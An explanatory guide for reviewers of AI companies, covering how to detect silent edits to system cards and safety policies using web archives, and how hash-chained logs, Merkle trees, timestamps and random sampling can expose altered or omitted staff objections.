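Reviewers can compare versions of a company's public documents without its permission. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves dated copies of web pages, and anyone can save their own.

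For example, a stored copy of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) from the day of release begins its section on dangerous capabilities with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI deleted that line within hours, for unclear reasons. The stored copy confirms the original wording, and the evidence for the deletion is Kahn's report.

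The deleted words could matter, because companies and lawmakers use the term "frontier" for the models that need the most scrutiny. But the original card also reported that GPT-4.5 did worse than some of OpenAI's earlier models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. A reviewer can't tell from comparing the two versions whether OpenAI wanted to remove an unflattering description of an expensive new product or someone decided that the term was inaccurate.

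Frequent copies of a page are more likely to reveal a change than occasional ones. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the launch post gave the rate at which the model made things up in one of OpenAI's own tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, tracked this figure in the Internet Archive's copies of the post. It was 4.2% in those saved from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m., 2% at 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again by the following evening. Someone who compared only the first copy with the last would have missed the change.

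OpenAI told Forlini that such results normally vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the post to give its best estimates. Some of the changes made Astra look better against its rivals, but OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test. The score of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might change the score back, because the higher one came from a setting that customers could not buy. Both figures could be genuine results, like the 4 and the 19 in the invented case, so a reader needs to know the test conditions to decide which to rely on. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on AI tests at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should explain what has changed when they revise a score.

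Software that tracks changes can also raise false alarms. On 4 September, ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' policy pages, detected that OpenAI's page for the GPT-5.5 system card no longer linked to a post about the Hugging Face attack. The lost link had been part of the page's navigation, where a link to Astra's safety overview had appeared. Websites often update such links automatically, so the change does not look suspicious.

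Before calling a change unannounced, a reviewer has to look everywhere the company might have announced it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define a fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reported that the company had removed this promise from its policy without mentioning the removal in the main version history. Lovely later updated the article because a marked-up comparison linked from the same page did discuss the change. Anthropic had therefore disclosed it, though not where most readers would look. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had also removed from its transparency website several commitments made with the Biden administration. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company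 appeared to have given no notice.

A company may also announce a new policy without drawing attention to what it left out. When OpenAI released a new version of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

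### A log that exposes later changes

A company can record objections in a way that lets outsiders check later whether anyone changed the record, even though they can't archive the company's internal chat.

The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

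In a tamper-evident log, the company computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, || means "joined to", and h_0 is any agreed starting value. Suppose a company logs five objections, and a manager later softens the third to "Longer time limits may affect the scores." This table uses invented four-character hashes because real ones are too long to compare by eye.

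| Entry | Original objection | Original hash | Hash after the change | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The model found two of the answers online." | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| 2 | "We tested refusals only in English." | a940 | a940 | Yes |
| 3 | "With an hour per task it solved 19, not 4." | 3fd2 | b05d | No |
| 4 | "Nobody watches the overnight test runs." | e86b | 19fa | No |
| 5 | "Two days is too short for the biology tests." | 51c7 | c3e4 | No |

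A reviewer who recomputes the hashes from the beginning finds that h_3, h_4 and h_5 all fail. Nobody changed entries 4 and 5, but their hashes fail because each hash depends on the one before it. To check entry 4, the reviewer can recompute its hash using the original third hash, 3fd2. If the result is e86b, entry 4 is intact.

This test works only if the original hashes are preserved. The company has the whole log on its own computers, so the manager could change entry 3, compute three new hashes and save them over the old ones in a fraction of a second. The forged log would then be consistent. To prevent this from going undetected, the company must give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an evaluator or a regulator. If the outsider has 51c7 and the forged log ends in c3e4, the outsider can tell that the log was altered.

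The outsider's copy also reveals a deletion at the end of the log. If someone removed entry 5, the first four entries would still form a valid chain, but it would end in e86b instead of 51c7. New entries don't cause false alarms. If the first five entries are unaltered, the fifth hash will still be 51c7 after the company has logged 300 objections.

If the company hands over a hash every Friday, a manager can alter Monday's objection until Friday without anyone noticing, so a daily or hourly handover is safer. A dishonest company could also keep two logs and show a different one to each outsider. The outsiders can prevent this by comparing the hashes they hold.

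### Timestamps and Merkle trees

Haber and Stornetta (1991) worked on the closely related problem of proving the date of a digital document when anyone can alter both the document and the date. They proposed procedures that would make it infeasible to falsify a date, even with the time-stamping service's help. In one, the service links the hashes of successive customers' documents in a chain, so inserting a backdated document would change every later link. The service receives only the hashes, so customers don't have to reveal their documents. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, noted that security depends on certain hash values being reliably available. Somebody therefore has to keep those values and show them to anyone who wants to check.

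In a simpler kind of trusted timestamp, described in the 2001 internet standard RFC 3161, the user sends a hash of the document to an authority, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the document existed by that time, provided that the authority is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key. The international standard ISO/IEC 18014 covers both this kind of timestamp and the linked kind.

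An engineer could timestamp her own objection by sending only a hash of it outside the company. But the text can't be recovered from the hash, so if the company deletes her message and she has no copy, the timestamp proves only that she once had some file. Keeping a copy could get her fired, as Margaret Mitchell's case at Google suggests, so the company should keep a sealed copy for her or let an outsider hold it.

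Long chains have another drawback. To prove that an early entry belongs to a log of a million, the company would have to supply data on all the entries after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who devised it in the 1970s, avoids this. The company hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries:

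root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the reviewer the entry, along with d and H(a || b). The reviewer hashes the entry to get c, computes H(c || d), combines the result with H(a || b), and checks that the answer equals the root an outsider holds. The reviewer never sees the other three entries, which is useful if they contain trade secrets.

A proof for one entry in a log of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) therefore takes about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

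These techniques are not new. May (1994) circulated a message on a cryptography mailing list in which the people behind a time-stamping service described plans to complete a tree more than once a minute and make the roots widely available. They knew of no court that had tested the method. Web browsers now use public logs built on Merkle trees to help detect fraudulent website certificates.

### Objections that never reached the log

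A log proves only that an entry has not changed since someone logged it. If the manager enters "Longer time limits may affect the scores" at the start, the log will preserve his wording and won't contain the engineer's. People who raise objections should therefore log them themselves. A valid hash also doesn't prove that an objection is correct, since a faulty test might have produced the 19 successes.

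To find objections that never reached the log, a reviewer needs copies from another source, such as the objectors. Suppose staff raised 200 objections, the company left 10 out of the log, and the reviewer has the originals of 20 chosen at random from the 200. The chance that those 20 include at least one of the missing 10 is about 66%.

To see why, take the 10 missing objections one at a time. The reviewer lacks 180 of the 200 originals, so the chance of not having the first missing objection is 180/200. If the reviewer doesn't have it, 199 objections remain, of which they lack 179, so the chance of also not having the second is 179/199. Continuing through all ten gives:

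P(reviewer has none) = 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

The chance that the reviewer has at least one of the 10 missing objections is 1 − 0.34, or 66%. A reviewer who finds all 20 originals in the log therefore cannot conclude that it is complete, since this would happen about a third of the time even with 10 objections missing. The reviewer would need 51 originals to raise the chance of catching an omission to 95%. If the company had left out only one objection, a reviewer with 20 originals would catch it 10% of the time.

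The calculation assumes that objections missing from the log are as likely to reach the reviewer as the others. They may be less likely to, because the staff whose objections a company suppresses are probably the most frightened. Suppose that the staff who wrote 50 of the 200 objections are too scared to share them, and that 8 of the 10 missing objections are among those 50. The reviewer then draws 20 originals from the remaining 150, only 2 of which are missing from the log. The chance of finding a missing objection falls to 25%. If all 10 were among the 50, it would be zero.

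Choosing people to interview can introduce the same bias. A manager who picks the interviewees may avoid known critics, while a reviewer who talks mainly to former employees with a grievance will probably hear of more suppressed objections than is typical. A biased sample can still prove that an objection is missing if the reviewer confirms that its author submitted it, but it can't show how often objections go missing.

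A company could make the sample random by changing its reporting system. Whenever someone submits an objection, the system would have a one in ten chance of sending an encrypted copy to an outside custodian. The company would not be able to see which objections had been sent, so a manager who wanted to drop one could not know whether the custodian had it. Frightened staff would not have to do anything extra. The method would still miss objections that people make only in conversation.

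### Privacy, privilege and candour

A permanent record of who criticised whom could do harm if it leaked. It could also break the law, since European rules require companies to delete personal data they no longer need, including old whistleblower reports. A company can reduce these risks by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the permanent log. It should add a long random number to each text before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with the hash of a short entry like "Approved" could guess the wording and check the guess. To delete an objection, the company erases the text and the random number and logs the date and reason. No one can read the text from the remaining hash, but a regulator might still treat the hash as personal data.

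A company could abuse this procedure by deleting embarrassing objections in the name of privacy, though the log would show how many it deleted and when. Three deletions among 200 old reports would not be surprising, but the company would need to explain 60 in the week before an audit.

When a company claims legal privilege over a message to a lawyer, it could similarly log the message's hash, date, sender and recipient, along with the privilege claim. The reviewer would then know that the message exists without reading it. If a judge later orders the company to hand it over, the reviewer can use the hash to check whether it was changed after it was logged.

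The effect on candour is harder to deal with. An engineer who knows that her words will be kept for years and could be read out in court may write more cautiously or phone instead. So logging every chat message would probably do more harm than good. It makes more sense to log only the objections that staff formally submit, much as NASA records a Formal Dissent only when someone asks for it. An objector who turns out to be wrong can add an entry withdrawing the objection, and both entries stay in the log. Some people will still prefer to say nothing, but the log would cover formal objections, which a company has the most reason to get rid of.

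No AI developer is publicly known to keep staff objections in a tamper-evident log. In its published policy, OpenAI promises only that its Compliance team tracks each concern. A developer might keep such a log privately, but unless an outsider held the latest hash, a reviewer could not tell from the log whether the company had altered it.

### A reviewer's checklist

The checks a reviewer can do depend on their access. Anyone can do the first group. The second requires files from the company, and the third requires direct access to the company's systems, which few evaluators have had.

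| Access | Check | What would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Save each safety policy and system card on the day it appears, then several more times that week | Wording or figures that change without a notice |
| Public documents | Compare each system card with earlier ones | A test that has disappeared or a result with less detail |
| Public documents | Read the version history and every document linked from it | A weakened promise that the company does not mention |
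| Supplied files | Ask for original electronic files with their version history, and open them immediately | A PDF or a new file in place of the working document |
| Supplied files | Compare each summary with the objector's own words | A missing number or a softened conclusion |
| Supplied files | Recompute the log's hashes and compare the latest with an outsider's copy | Any mismatch |
| Supplied files | Look for independently held originals in the log | An objection that its author submitted but the log lacks |
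| Supplied files | Ask for a list of withheld documents, with dates and reasons | A gap around the time of a disputed decision |
| Direct access | Search chat, email and complaint systems without staff choosing the results | An objection that was not in the supplied files |
| Direct access | Restore a backup from before the dispute and compare it with the current records | A message or row that exists only in the backup |
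| Direct access | Read the audit trail, which records who changed or deleted each document, and find out who can edit it | Missing days, or an administrator who can erase their own actions |
| Direct access | Choose interviewees at random from the full staff list and speak to them privately | Several people who remember an objection that is not on file |

The Centre for AI Security and Safety did a version of the second check when it compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not test the models, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
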